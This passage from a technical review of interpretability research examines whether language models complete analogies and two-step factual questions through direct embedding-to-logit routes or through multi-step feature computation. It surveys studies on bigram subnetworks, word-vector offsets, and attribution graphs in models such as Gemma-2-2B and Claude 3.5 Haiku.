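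Edge weights in raw logits are still useful for ranking direct contributions on one prompt. Calculating how much a contribution changes the probability of "cat" requires applying the cap and the softmax to the complete logits.

### The first MLP as part of the embedding

The MLP in layer 0, the first layer, is a borderline case. At the token "kitten", its input is only the token's embedding plus whatever the first attention step has added. If attention adds little there, the MLP's output is nearly the same wherever "kitten" appears. The embedding and this output together act as an extended embedding, a richer but still almost fixed vector for the token. A route that begins with this vector is not strictly direct, because it passes through an MLP, but it is more like a lookup than a multi-step computation such as working out an analogy.

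One such route is among the paths Chen and colleagues found when they traced how GPT-2-small chooses between two names, one of which has appeared twice. The route runs from the embedding of the repeated name through the layer-0 MLP at the same position, and then through a layer-8 head to the end of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also found that layer-0 components received high credit on every prompt, including ones that did not involve the task. They compared task prompts with matched controls and recorded how often each component appeared among the inputs to the heads that perform the task. For the known task components in layers 2 to 6, this share fell by 30 to 70 percentage points on the controls. The share for layer-0 components hardly changed, and they compare these components to a bias term, a constant that a model adds whatever the input. A strong path from "kitten" through layer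 0 would therefore need a similar comparison before it counted as an explanation of "cat".

Alagbe and colleagues use "embedding" loosely. On the teacher prompt, they call one layer-0 feature "embedding-level", although it is a transcoder feature, which represents part of an MLP's output. Suppressing this feature alone changed the answer from "school" to "the". If they use the term the same way for the puppy prompt, their "embedding-to-logit connections" may include routes through the first MLP. Routes with and without the layer-0 MLP need separate measurements. Results from Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model do not help here because its first layer has no MLP.

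### Path length depends on the transcoder

Indirect routes are harder to measure than direct ones because their number of steps depends on the tool used. Ameisen and colleagues made two graphs of the same capital-city analogy, one with cross-layer transcoders and one with per-layer transcoders. The average path from an embedding to a logit had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

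Much of the difference comes from amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain.

The shorter path is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

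The Gemma Scope transcoders in the analogy study are per-layer, although Alagbe and colleagues call them "cross-layer". *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites an actual cross-layer set for Gemma-2-2B. That set has 426,000 features in total, almost exactly as many as 26 per-layer transcoders with 16,384 features each, so the two are easy to confuse.

A cross-layer transcoder might considerably shorten the paths in the study's "multi-hop" backbones, but it would not make them direct, because even a path with only one feature in the middle passes through an MLP.

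The edge from an embedding to a logit does not depend on the transcoder, because its formula contains only the model's own embeddings, attention weights, matrices and normalising factors. A different transcoder would change the features and their edges, and therefore the direct edge's apparent share of total influence, but not its value. Anyone with the weights of Gemma-2-2B could compute the direct edge for "kitten" and "cat" without a transcoder.

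## Evidence that direct routes shape predictions

The simplest transformer has no attention or MLP layers. It looks up a token's embedding and immediately applies the unembedding, so the direct route from embedding to logits is the whole model. Elhage and colleagues began with this zero-layer transformer and then added attention layers one at a time.

### Models with few or no layers

In a zero-layer transformer, the logit of token v after token t is u(v) · e(t). The model sees no other token, so the best it can learn is how often v follows t in its training text:

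u(v) · e(t) ≈ log P(v | t) + a constant

These frequencies are called bigram or word-pair statistics. Larger transformers contain the same term, but their other parts also predict common word pairs, so the skip path tends to predict the pairs that those parts miss. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama", which often follows "Barack" even though no general rule of grammar predicts it.

Adding one attention layer gives the model three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model can raise the score of "nes", the next part of "Knesset". In the puppy prompt, "kitten … to cat" would be a skip-trigram. These routes run only through attention, so they are direct but are not skip paths.

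Each head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables, which can be computed from the weights without running the model. One gives the score for attending from each current token to each earlier token, and the other gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of every next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tables and the token positions together determine how the head changes the logits on any prompt. But the effect of one earlier token cannot be read from its entries alone, because the head's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight on that token also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

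Ten of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, meaning that groups of tokens in their second tables mainly raised their own scores. Elhage and colleagues consider their measure of copying imperfect, but they got the same impression from reading the tables. The copying heads also raised the scores of similar tokens, though by less. The worked example above assumes this pattern for "kitten" and "cat".

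Splitting the pattern into two tables also causes errors. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the second table does not depend on the current token.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length improved the predictions of a two-layer model without MLPs. They saved the attention patterns from a normal run and reused them in every later run. They first kept the heads' outputs out of the residual stream, which left only the skip path. They then allowed paths through one head, and finally chains of two. Paths through single heads, especially second-layer heads, improved predictions most, and the chains added little.

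Many of those second-layer heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They rely on a first-layer head that marks each position with the token before it. The copied token affects the logits directly, but choosing it takes two steps, so even in a model with no MLPs, a direct route can depend on a longer computation that controls its attention.

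### Word pairs in larger models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the parts of trained models that predict word pairs. They studied GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion. For each model, they trained a mask that kept some parameters and set the rest to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the model's predictions match word-pair frequencies, and in most runs penalised them for keeping many parameters. They always kept the embeddings and unembeddings.

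Every model tested contained a subnetwork whose surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 with surprisals computed from real word-pair frequencies. (Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token.) For the full models, which use the whole context, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.74. The subnetworks stopped improving at roughly 10 million parameters, regardless of model size. In the largest Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959.

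This is not evidence for a direct route in the strict sense, because a mask that kept nothing would leave only the skip path, and the subnetworks had to add to it. The first MLP contained more of their parameters than any other part of the model. By the end of training, MLPs made up 82.1% of the subnetwork in the largest Pythia model, and attention made up the rest.

Still, the first MLP in a Pythia model is close to a lookup table. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding and always gives the same output for the same token. In GPT-2, the first MLP also receives the output of the first attention step. These results therefore mainly concern the extended embedding, which is a token's embedding plus the first MLP's output.

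Measurements of the residual stream also suggest that the raw embedding is a poor predictor of the next token. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from the stream at each layer to the model's input and final vectors, and measured how much each map rotates a vector. Across the first layer of GPT-2 large, the median rotation to the final vectors fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, while the rotation back to the input embeddings rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. The subnetworks reproduced much of this change, but random subnetworks of the same size and layout did not.

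Removing a word-pair subnetwork made the model produce incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. But this result does not show that the loss of word-pair prediction caused the failure. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so damage to the first layer should disrupt almost anything the model does.

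Training a mask may also build a function instead of finding one. Chang and Bergen obtained high correlations even from randomly initialised models, particularly when they gave the models trained embeddings and unembeddings. These correlations were lower than in trained models, and the removal results show that the subnetworks in trained models matter. Still, a high correlation alone is weak evidence that the full model predicts word pairs the way the subnetwork does.

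Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extracted word pairs without training a mask or running the model on any text. Because an MLP's output does not divide neatly among its inputs, they used jets, which are generalised Taylor expansions that approximate a function near a chosen point. They choose the output of a single path as that point, so that they can evaluate the path on its own. The remainder contains whatever the separate paths fail to reproduce.

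The simplest version normalises a token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the skip path's score for every possible next token. The version for a path through one MLP first applies that MLP to the embedding alone. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary produces a table of word pairs.

Chen, Xu and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters. Early in OLMo-7B's training, the top token pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Later they included "at least", and the top ten stabilised after about 200,000 of the 555,000 training steps. Some MLPs had recognisable roles. For example, the path through OLMo-7B's third MLP promoted the suffix "-ing" after the current token. When the researchers removed such MLPs, the relevant logits fell in every case they tested.

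These roles belong to routes that include an MLP. The tables also cover the skip path, but the removal experiments did not test it because it has no component to remove.

Chen, Xu and colleagues state that their expansions are not meant to approximate the original function in any strict sense, that the size of the remainder is an empirical question, and that the same model can be expanded in different ways. A pair's high score in the tables means that one path, taken alone, would favour it, but the full model may still favour another token.

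### Related words in attention weights

The word-pair results all concern the current token. In the puppy prompt, the current token is "to", so these results provide little evidence about "kitten", which can affect the answer only through attention.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) provide evidence closer to this case in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads. For each head, they multiplied the value and output matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides. The result, which ignores normalisation and biases, is a table of every attended token's effect on every output token. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of table for one-layer models, but the heads in this study sit among MLPs.

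They then listed the 50 strongest pairs for some of the heads. One late head in GPT-2 medium linked prepositions to nouns that often follow them, such as "on" to "behalf" and "during" to "periods". Another completed names, such as "McC" to "McCain".

A late head in the smallest GPT-2 model linked words with related meanings. Its top pairs included "tales" and "stories", "chores" and "duties", and "barriers" and "fences". It also linked "documentaries" to "films", so the weights of a single head can evidently connect a specific word to a more general one. Many of the other top pairs were the singular and plural of the same word.

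All of these links are attention-only routes, with no MLP between the embedding and the logits. They are the best evidence that a head could lead directly from "kitten" to "cat". But Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand, and 50 pairs are a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.5 billion in each table. For the semantic head, they also kept only pairs in which both words occur in a collection of film reviews. The lists show that such links exist, but not how common they are.

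The tables also don't show how often the model uses a link. They are computed as if the head received an unaltered embedding, but a late head receives a stream that many earlier steps have added to. Dar and colleagues compared weights with activity on 60 film reviews. The tokens associated with the most active weights overlapped more with the tokens associated with the actual residual stream than with those associated with a randomly chosen one. This supports reading the weights as words, but the researchers did not remove a head to check whether a prediction changed.

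Chen, Xu and colleagues removed attention heads. They also built tables of three-token patterns for the first attention layer of OLMo-7B, using only paths from embedding through attention to unembedding. One head supported phrases of the form "for … purposes", where the middle word is the current token. Others supported dates, mathematical notation, and phrases such as "into account".

The effects of removal were very small:

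| Role of the removed head | Change in logit | Change in odds if other logits stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and LaTeX | −0.1570 | −15% |
| Dates | −0.0093 | −0.9% |
| "for … purposes" | −0.0019 | −0.2% |
| "into account" or "into consideration" | −0.0001 | −0.01% |

Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that the effects vary because other parts of the model may support the same phrase, so that removing one head makes little difference, and because the tables cover only some of the paths through each head. Removing a head also removes its indirect routes, so the direct route's own effect could be larger or smaller than these figures.

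These four heads are all in the first layer, and a later head might have a greater effect. Still, they show that a sensible pattern in the weights is weak evidence of its importance. The "into account" head's role makes sense, but removing the head barely changed the logit.

### Tracing credit back to input words

Tables of weights describe what a route could do on any prompt. Two methods from 2026 instead take one prompt and one answer and divide the credit for the answer among the input tokens.

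UNPACK, a method by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, starts with each component's contribution to the logit and works backwards. For an attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head attended to, then splits each position's share equally among the query, the key and the value. For an MLP, it divides the credit among neurons and then among the earlier components that activated them. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches input embeddings, recording the paths along the way.

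UNPACK therefore assigns credit to whatever determined where a head attended, while an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves this out. UNPACK's paths can pass through any mixture of attention and MLPs, so an embedding's total credit combines direct and indirect routes.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked the strengths that UNPACK assigns to connections by comparing them with the rise in perplexity when those connections were cut. They made 56 to 156 cuts in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each cut disconnected one component from either the later MLPs or the later attention steps. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average.

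Among components in the same layer, the two rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention. This agreement supports the estimated strengths of individual connections across ordinary text, but the comparison does not test whether a complete path from an embedding to a logit was responsible for a particular answer.

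When Chen, Plaat and van Stein disconnected the embedding from the MLPs, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 in all five models, even though the skip path and the routes that carry embeddings through attention alone were still open. Part of the damage presumably came from giving the MLPs inputs unlike any in training, but direct routes were still far from enough for these models to predict ordinary text.

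Another experiment shows how one word can both promote and suppress the same answer. GPT-2 small was given prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Alice". In control prompts, where no name appears twice, the name in the position of the second "Bob" received 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting that same name. When the name was a repeat, its share fell to 7.3%, slightly below the 8.7% that the same position received for predicting an unrelated name. According to the path analysis, the drop comes from heads that attend to the second mention and suppress the repeated name.

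The total credit for a word such as "kitten" is therefore a poor guide to the strength of any one route from it.

The credit also depends on rules that are not part of the model. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum can make individual shares very large, so UNPACK limits them. Without the limit, its ranking of input tokens did no better than chance on 15 test prompts, but a wide range of settings for the limit worked about equally well. Chen, Plaat and van Stein stress that their scores measure contribution to a run, not the causal effect of an intervention.

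In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) send the answer's unembedding vector backwards through the model, including its attention and MLPs, using linear approximations for the nonlinear steps. This produces a vector at each input position, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's embedding. They use "direct" only for the skip path.

They tested the scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion parameters, by replacing embeddings with zeros. In the disruption test they removed the highest-scoring tokens, so a good ranking should leave the answer with a low probability. In the recovery test they kept only those tokens, so a good ranking should leave it with a high one. The results summarise several numbers of removed or kept tokens:

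| Task | Disruption, random ranking | Disruption, new method | Recovery, random ranking | Recovery, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts | 14.22 | 5.79 | 22.78 | 33.88 |
| Questions about a passage | 50.64 | 17.73 | 52.39 | 92.51 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84.44 | 69.34 | 85.93 | 99.51 |

The method clearly identifies tokens that matter, but ranking tokens by the last layer's attention did slightly better on the disruption test for factual sentences, with a score of 5.26. Multiplying each embedding by the ordinary gradient did barely better than a random ranking on factual sentences when the two tests were combined. An attribution graph uses a similar product, but it blocks the MLPs and freezes attention first, so this failure does not apply to its direct edges.

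Replacing a token's embedding with zeros blocks every route from that token at once. If "kitten" scored highly and zeroing its embedding stopped the model from answering "cat", this would show that the answer depended on the word, but not whether the word's influence was direct or passed through many MLPs.

### Associations the model keeps but does not always express

A word pair can remain in a model's weights even after training has changed how often the model uses it. Chen, Xu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which developers had trained further on human feedback. On a standard test of toxic output, the original model scored 21.25 and the chat version scored 0. Yet the probability that the word-pair tables gave to a set of toxic pairs fell by only about 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377.

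The associations also seemed to remain available in the chat version. Without added context, provocative prompts led to toxic text 38% of the time in the original model and 23% in the chat version. With the most explicit added context, the rates rose to 88% and 84%. The tables combine skip paths with paths through one MLP, and nobody removed the toxic pairs to test whether they caused these outputs. But the comparison shows that the same short-range associations can accompany very different behaviour, depending on the rest of the model and the prompt.

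The GPT-2 head that links "documentaries" to "films" makes a direct route between "kitten" and "cat" plausible, although none of these studies examined Gemma-2-2B. The weights alone cannot show whether such a route produced the answer, because that also depends on how strongly the heads attended to "kitten" in that run and how much the rest of the model favoured "cat" over "kitten" and "dog".

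## Why closely related words make an analogy easy to shortcut

To complete an analogy such as "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to", the solver is meant to work out how "puppy" and "dog" are related, then apply the same relation to "kitten". But "cat" is also one of the first words that "kitten" brings to mind, so a system could answer correctly while ignoring "puppy" and "dog", and we can't tell from the answer alone whether it used the relation.

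The difference shows only when association and relation lead to different answers. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, give the example of asking what a chicken belongs to in the way that a horse belongs to a stable. Adults answer "chicken coop", while young children often answer "egg".

### Analogies as arithmetic on word vectors

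Researchers ran into this problem before the current generation of language models, when they tested word vectors. Programs such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that surround it in a large collection of text, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

The vector-offset method treats a relation as a displacement between two such vectors. To complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to", it subtracts the vector for "debug" from the one for "debugging", adds the difference to "scream", and looks for the nearest word. If a and a* are the first pair and b is the cue word, the answer is the word x with the highest value of

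cos(x, a* − a + b)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. If the step from a verb to its "-ing" form is always about the same displacement, the sum lands near "screaming". Many researchers took the method's success as evidence that word vectors encode relations in this way.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the method can succeed without any consistent displacement. "Debug" and "debugging" have similar vectors, so adding the small difference between them to "scream" gives a vector that is still close to "scream". If "screaming" is the nearest word to "scream", the method will find it.

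### Baselines that ignore part of the analogy

To measure how often this happens, Linzen compared the offset method with simpler rules on a standard set of 19,544 problems in 14 categories, which range from capitals and currencies to plurals and verb forms. One rule dropped the first word and looked for the word closest to a* + b. Another dropped the whole first pair and returned the nearest neighbour of the cue word. Neither rule, nor the offset method in its usual form, could answer with a word from the problem itself. Linzen used three sets of word2vec vectors, which differed mainly in how many words on either side counted as context:

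| Context on either side | Offset method | Without the first word | Cue word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | about 12% | about 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | about 31% | about 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | about 32% | about 25% |

A random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right, so 25% accuracy from the cue word alone is high. The offset method still did much better overall, so the first pair usually helped.

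How much of the accuracy word similarity could explain depended on the relation. With the five-word context, the nearest neighbour of the cue word was the right answer to 70% of the plural problems, such as "banana" to "bananas". Subtracting the displacement instead of adding it still gave 45%. A high score on plurals therefore shows mainly that singulars and plurals have similar vectors. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "bad" to "worst", so success there is better evidence for a consistent displacement. The offset method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the categories, with high scores for capitals and comparatives and low scores for currencies and adverbs.

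Linzen also reversed every problem, so that "debugging" came before "debug". This changes only the sign of the displacement, so a method that depended only on displacements should do equally well. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, with drops from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. The cities are a special case because many share a state, so no single displacement can lead from the state back to the right city. But across all the categories, changes in the offset method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with changes in the accuracy of the cue word alone. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes the same weakness in other offset methods, which do worse as the related words become less similar.

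### Excluding the prompt's own words

All these scores depend on the rule that the answer cannot be a word from the problem. When Linzen lifted the rule, the offset method returned the cue word in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. For "debug is to debugging as scream is to", it would typically return "scream".

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains this by splitting the score into parts. Suppose all the word vectors have length one. Let b* be the right answer, and let o₁ = a* − a and o₂ = b* − b be the displacements within the two pairs. The right answer's lead over the cue word is then

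o₁ · o₂ − (1 − b · b*)

The first term measures how well the two displacements agree, and the second measures how dissimilar the answer is to the cue word. The answer wins only if the first term is larger than the second. For displacements of equal length, this requires an angle of less than 60 degrees between them. Linzen's 93% suggests that real pairs rarely agree that well.

As Linzen acknowledges, a person who understands the task would also rule out the words in the question. But when the programmer builds that knowledge into the search, the score reflects the programmer's rule as well as the vectors. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) also warns that the exclusion drastically raises scores and may bias the results.

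### From word vectors to "kitten" and "cat"

An attention head that copies "kitten" to the end of the prompt would do roughly what Linzen's cue-word baseline does, but without a rule against repeating words from the prompt. As in the numerical example above, it would favour "kitten" itself. An explanation based on a copying route must therefore also identify what stops the model from predicting "kitten".

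Transcoder features might suppress the copied word, but then the answer would depend on MLPs. An attention head could also suppress it, as some heads in GPT-2 small do with repeated names, and the explanation would then need no MLPs. No suppression would be needed if the head that copies "kitten" turned it into "cat" instead. After the "to" feature was suppressed, the model repeated city names. This fits the idea that the model copies by default and that other parts of it normally limit the copying, although such a strong intervention could have caused the repetition in other ways.

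Ruling out the prompt's words would help "cat" by removing "dog", "puppy" and "kitten" as competitors, but it would leave "kittens". In Linzen's vectors, a plural was often the nearest neighbour of its singular, so "kittens" could easily be closer to "kitten" than "cat" is. The model would then need something other than similarity to favour a different word over another form of the same word.

Other prompts besides the puppy one also have a shortcut available. "Germany" is strongly associated with "Berlin" and is a country like "France", so a solver could reach it from those two words without considering "Paris". With the widest context in Linzen's tests, the rule that ignored the first word accounted for much more of the accuracy on well-known capitals than it did with the narrowest. Yet "Germany", "Italy" and "Japan" all disappeared when Alagbe and colleagues suppressed their backbones.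 A close relationship between cue word and answer makes a shortcut possible, but it does not explain why only "cat" survived.

### How much language models rely on association

Language models are much more complex than word vectors and can use the whole prompt in many ways, so Johnson and colleagues tested eight language models on Dutch analogies from an online learning platform, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved 872 of them. The best models did better than 12-year-olds and approached adult level. But the models could also solve most of the problems from the cue word alone, without the first pair.

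Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do, but that association does not fully account for the models' scores. The models also made different mistakes from the children. The test with the cue word alone shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a model used it when the first pair was also given.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared six models' answers with people's answers on 846 analogies. They ran four wordings of each problem ten times per model, which gave 203,040 model answers and 26,265 human ones. They then tested which simple rule best predicted the answers. One rule was the vector offset, which they call the parallelogram rule because the four words of a perfect analogy form a parallelogram. Another used only similarity to the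 cue word. Each rule ranked about 2.2 million words, using a separate set of word vectors called GloVe.

The top 0.1% of the similarity ranking contained 89% of the models' answers and 84% of people's, compared with 86% and 78% for the parallelogram rule. This is a loose test, since 0.1% of the vocabulary is about 2,200 words. Near the top of the rankings, the parallelogram rule captured more of the models' answers, and similarity overtook it only at rank 80. But the parallelogram rule's first choice matched only 6.3% of the models' answers.

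The parallelogram rule was better at predicting which answers people considered good. Liu and colleagues recruited 390 people to rate how well the second pair matched the first, and most of the models received higher average ratings than the human participants. The models' advantage tended to be larger where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones (standardised coefficient 0.205) and smaller where their answers were more similar to the cue word (−0.097). Answers close to the cue word can still be good, as in "kitten : cat :: chick : chicken", which the instructions for raters gave as an example of a good analogy.

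A model's answers can fit a parallelogram even if the model does not compute one, so these results do not show how it arrives at an answer. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with internal vectors from four of the models, and these predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did. The best coefficient was 0.094, for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.193 for GloVe.

### Evidence that models also use the relation

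A better test of whether models use the relation is to give them analogies they cannot solve without it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, started with 50,000 analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They used direct prompts such as "The author of 1984 is" to check whether the model knew both facts in each analogy, and kept only those where it did. They then discarded any that the model could complete from "1984 is to" alone, or from a version of the prompt without "Jane Austen".

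From the remaining cases, they sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect ones for each of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They blocked attention from the final "to" to one earlier word at a time, over a moving window of layers. Blocking attention to the first word had little effect, but blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers clearly reduced accuracy. If the models had relied only on the cue word, blocking attention to "Jane Austen" would not have reduced accuracy.

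Lee and colleagues also inserted internal vectors from these positions into a second prompt that led the model to describe them. The model could describe the entities about equally well whether or not it had solved the analogy, but the relation, such as "author of", was much easier to recover when it had answered correctly.

In a more direct test, researchers took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with a pair that had the same relation, from an analogy the model had got right. This corrected 32.3% to 38.4% of the errors, depending on the model. The cue word was unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the first pair. For the remaining errors, the researchers copied internal vectors from the second word, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This corrected a further 25.9% to 38.1%, but that result is for the best combination of layers, so it probably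 overstates how well the method works.

These experiments show that models can use a relation when they have to. Because Lee and colleagues had removed cases where the cue word is enough, the experiments don't show whether models also use the relation in those cases. Lee and colleagues' filter would have excluded the puppy prompt if Gemma-2-2B completes "kitten is to" with "cat", but Alagbe and colleagues do not report checking whether it does.

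Lee and colleagues also tested analogies between short stories. They asked models which of two stories was analogous to a third, where the wrong option shared many of the third story's nouns. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Gemma-2-9B-it, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, got both right on 219 of 360 questions, or 61%. It evidently used more than shared words, but it still failed often. When the main model they analysed failed, its internal vectors tended to match the misleading story more closely than the analogous one across most layers.

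The accuracy of larger models also depends on how far apart in meaning the two pairs are. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that they score 30 to 40% lower on analogies like "blindness : sight :: poverty : ?" than on easier ones like "blindness : sight :: deafness : ?". A solver that used only the cue word ("poverty" or "deafness") would be unaffected by the first pair, but this comparison doesn't isolate the first pair's effect because the cue words differ too.

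### A direct route that uses a relation

A model does not always need a long chain of features to use the relation. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on facts about 20 invented entities in two groups of ten. Each entity had a counterpart in the other group. The model saw these pairs as sequences of the form "entity, f, counterpart", where the special token f signals that the counterpart comes next. A tenth of the pairs were held out for testing, which meant only one pair in the default setting, but the researchers also tried larger sets.

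As the model learned to complete unseen pairs, the position of f attended more strongly to the entity before it. At the same time, the embedding of f came to point from the entity's embedding towards its counterpart's unembedding. The researchers conclude that the model adds two vectors:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

This is the vector-offset method inside a transformer. Both parts of the sum can reach the logits directly, the entity through one attention head and f along the skip path. The model also had an MLP, so it may compute more than this sum.

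An ordinary analogy has no token like f, so in the puppy prompt the model has to obtain the relation from "puppy" and "dog". Features could compute it, but in principle attention heads could too, by adding a copy of "dog" and subtracting a copy of "puppy". A direct route could therefore carry out the whole offset calculation, or it could take a shortcut and ignore the first pair.

Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used prompts with arbitrary symbols so that the models could not rely on associations from training. In the later layers, the vectors of corresponding entities moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. They acknowledge that this evidence is mainly correlational, and it comes from prompts that deliberately avoided associated words such as "kitten" and "cat".

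### Opposites are close neighbours too

Similarity is more clearly insufficient when the task is to find an opposite. "Small" and "large" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar, like those of "small" and "tiny". A route that only promotes words similar to "small" cannot distinguish a request for a synonym from a request for an antonym, so some other part of the model has to supply the relation.

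Function vectors are one candidate. Researchers make one by giving a model examples of a relation, finding the roughly ten attention heads that matter most for the right answers, and summing those heads' outputs. They can then add the vector to the model's activations on a prompt that contains only "rich" and see whether the model predicts "poor".

A 2025 Anthropic experiment shows that transcoder features can also determine the relation. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and found antonym features in the middle layers near the end of each prompt. They suppressed these and substituted synonym features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". The model then produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. The features for saying "large" became less active, while earlier features did not change.

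For the substitution, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and the answer changed only once activity reached about four times normal. The experiment therefore shows that these features can change the answer, but not how much they contribute when the model handles an ordinary request for a synonym.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the request for an opposite unchanged but replaced early features for size at the position of "small" with features for temperature from a prompt about "hot". The model then gave an opposite of "hot", even though the embedding of "small" and every direct route from it were still in place.

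The feature swap shows that a model can produce a synonym through features, so a synonym is not in itself a sign of a direct route from the word in the prompt to its neighbours. The "petit" that Kamath and colleagues obtained by inhibiting "opposite" features could therefore have come from either mechanism. So could "cat" after "kitten", since features for young animals or for pets could link the two words just as well as an attention head could.

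## Two-step factual questions and the shortcuts around them

Questions with an unstated middle fact are easier to study than the puppy analogy, where it is hard to check whether a model used the relation because no single word stands for it. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model should get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so researchers can look for it inside the model, replace it with another state, and see whether the answer changes.

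### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. (The antonym experiments described above come from the same study.) They built an attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and grouped related features by hand. The graph contained these paths:

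- Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
- The Texas features and the general capital features together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features.
- An edge also runs from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas.

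Lindsey and colleagues call the edge that bypasses Texas a shortcut, and conclude that the model uses it alongside genuine two-step reasoning. They often found one group of features influencing another along several paths of different lengths. When the short and long paths have the same effect, as they do here, the arrangement is called a coherent feedforward loop, a term from biology.

To test the graph, the researchers set one group of features at a time to −2 times its normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features produced other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the Texas features reduced "Austin" to 6% or less, even though the Dallas features stayed active.

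They then inhibited Texas in the same way and activated features for another place, which they had found by asking the same kind of question about a different city:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

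A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain "Constantinople", so the model must be able to look up the capital of whatever place the middle features represent. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states needed more strength because they fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on this prompt.

The experiments do not show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity does more than remove their contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas features add 3 to the "Austin" logit and the shortcut adds 4. Removing the Texas features would leave 4, which might be enough for the model to answer "Austin". At −2 times their normal activity, the Texas features subtract 6, and the total falls to −2. A shortcut that could produce the answer alone might therefore fail to produce it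 in this test.

The Dallas graph is also probably clearer than most, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those.

### One hundred capital questions in Gemma-2-2B

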